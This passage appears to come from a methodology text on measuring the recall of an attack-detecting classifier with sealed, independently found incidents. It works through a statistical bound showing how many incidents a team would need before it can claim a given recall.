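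4. Only then let the developers read the incident and add it to the training data.
5. If it belongs to a known cluster, record the result separately, because it measures recall on repeated attacks.

As with any sealed test, an incident counts only if someone found it without the classifier's help. The team can also score other frozen versions of the classifier on the same incident, as long as it chose those versions beforehand.

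The classifier can change between incidents without making the results too optimistic, because each version is tested on an attack that had no influence on it. The limit for a perfect result then applies to the average recall of the versions tested.

1. If the versions have recalls r₁ to rₙ, they catch n independent new incidents with probability r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.
2. This product is never larger than the average recall raised to the power n.
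3. If the average recall is 0.78 or less, the versions therefore catch 12 incidents out of 12 at most about 5% of the time.

The same bound holds when earlier results influence later versions, as long as the team fixes the number of incidents in advance. The bound doesn't show that the latest version is as good as the average, since a recent change may have made it worse.

The team can keep using the original 12 clusters for cross-validation, error analysis and design, and base its claims about recall on the new incidents. But if two unrelated incidents arrive each month, collecting the 29 needed to show recall of at least 90% takes more than 14 months, and the classifier must catch all 29. The attacks may also change during that time. A team that has to decide sooner can ask a custodian to seal a few clusters before development starts, and accept a much weaker claim about recall.
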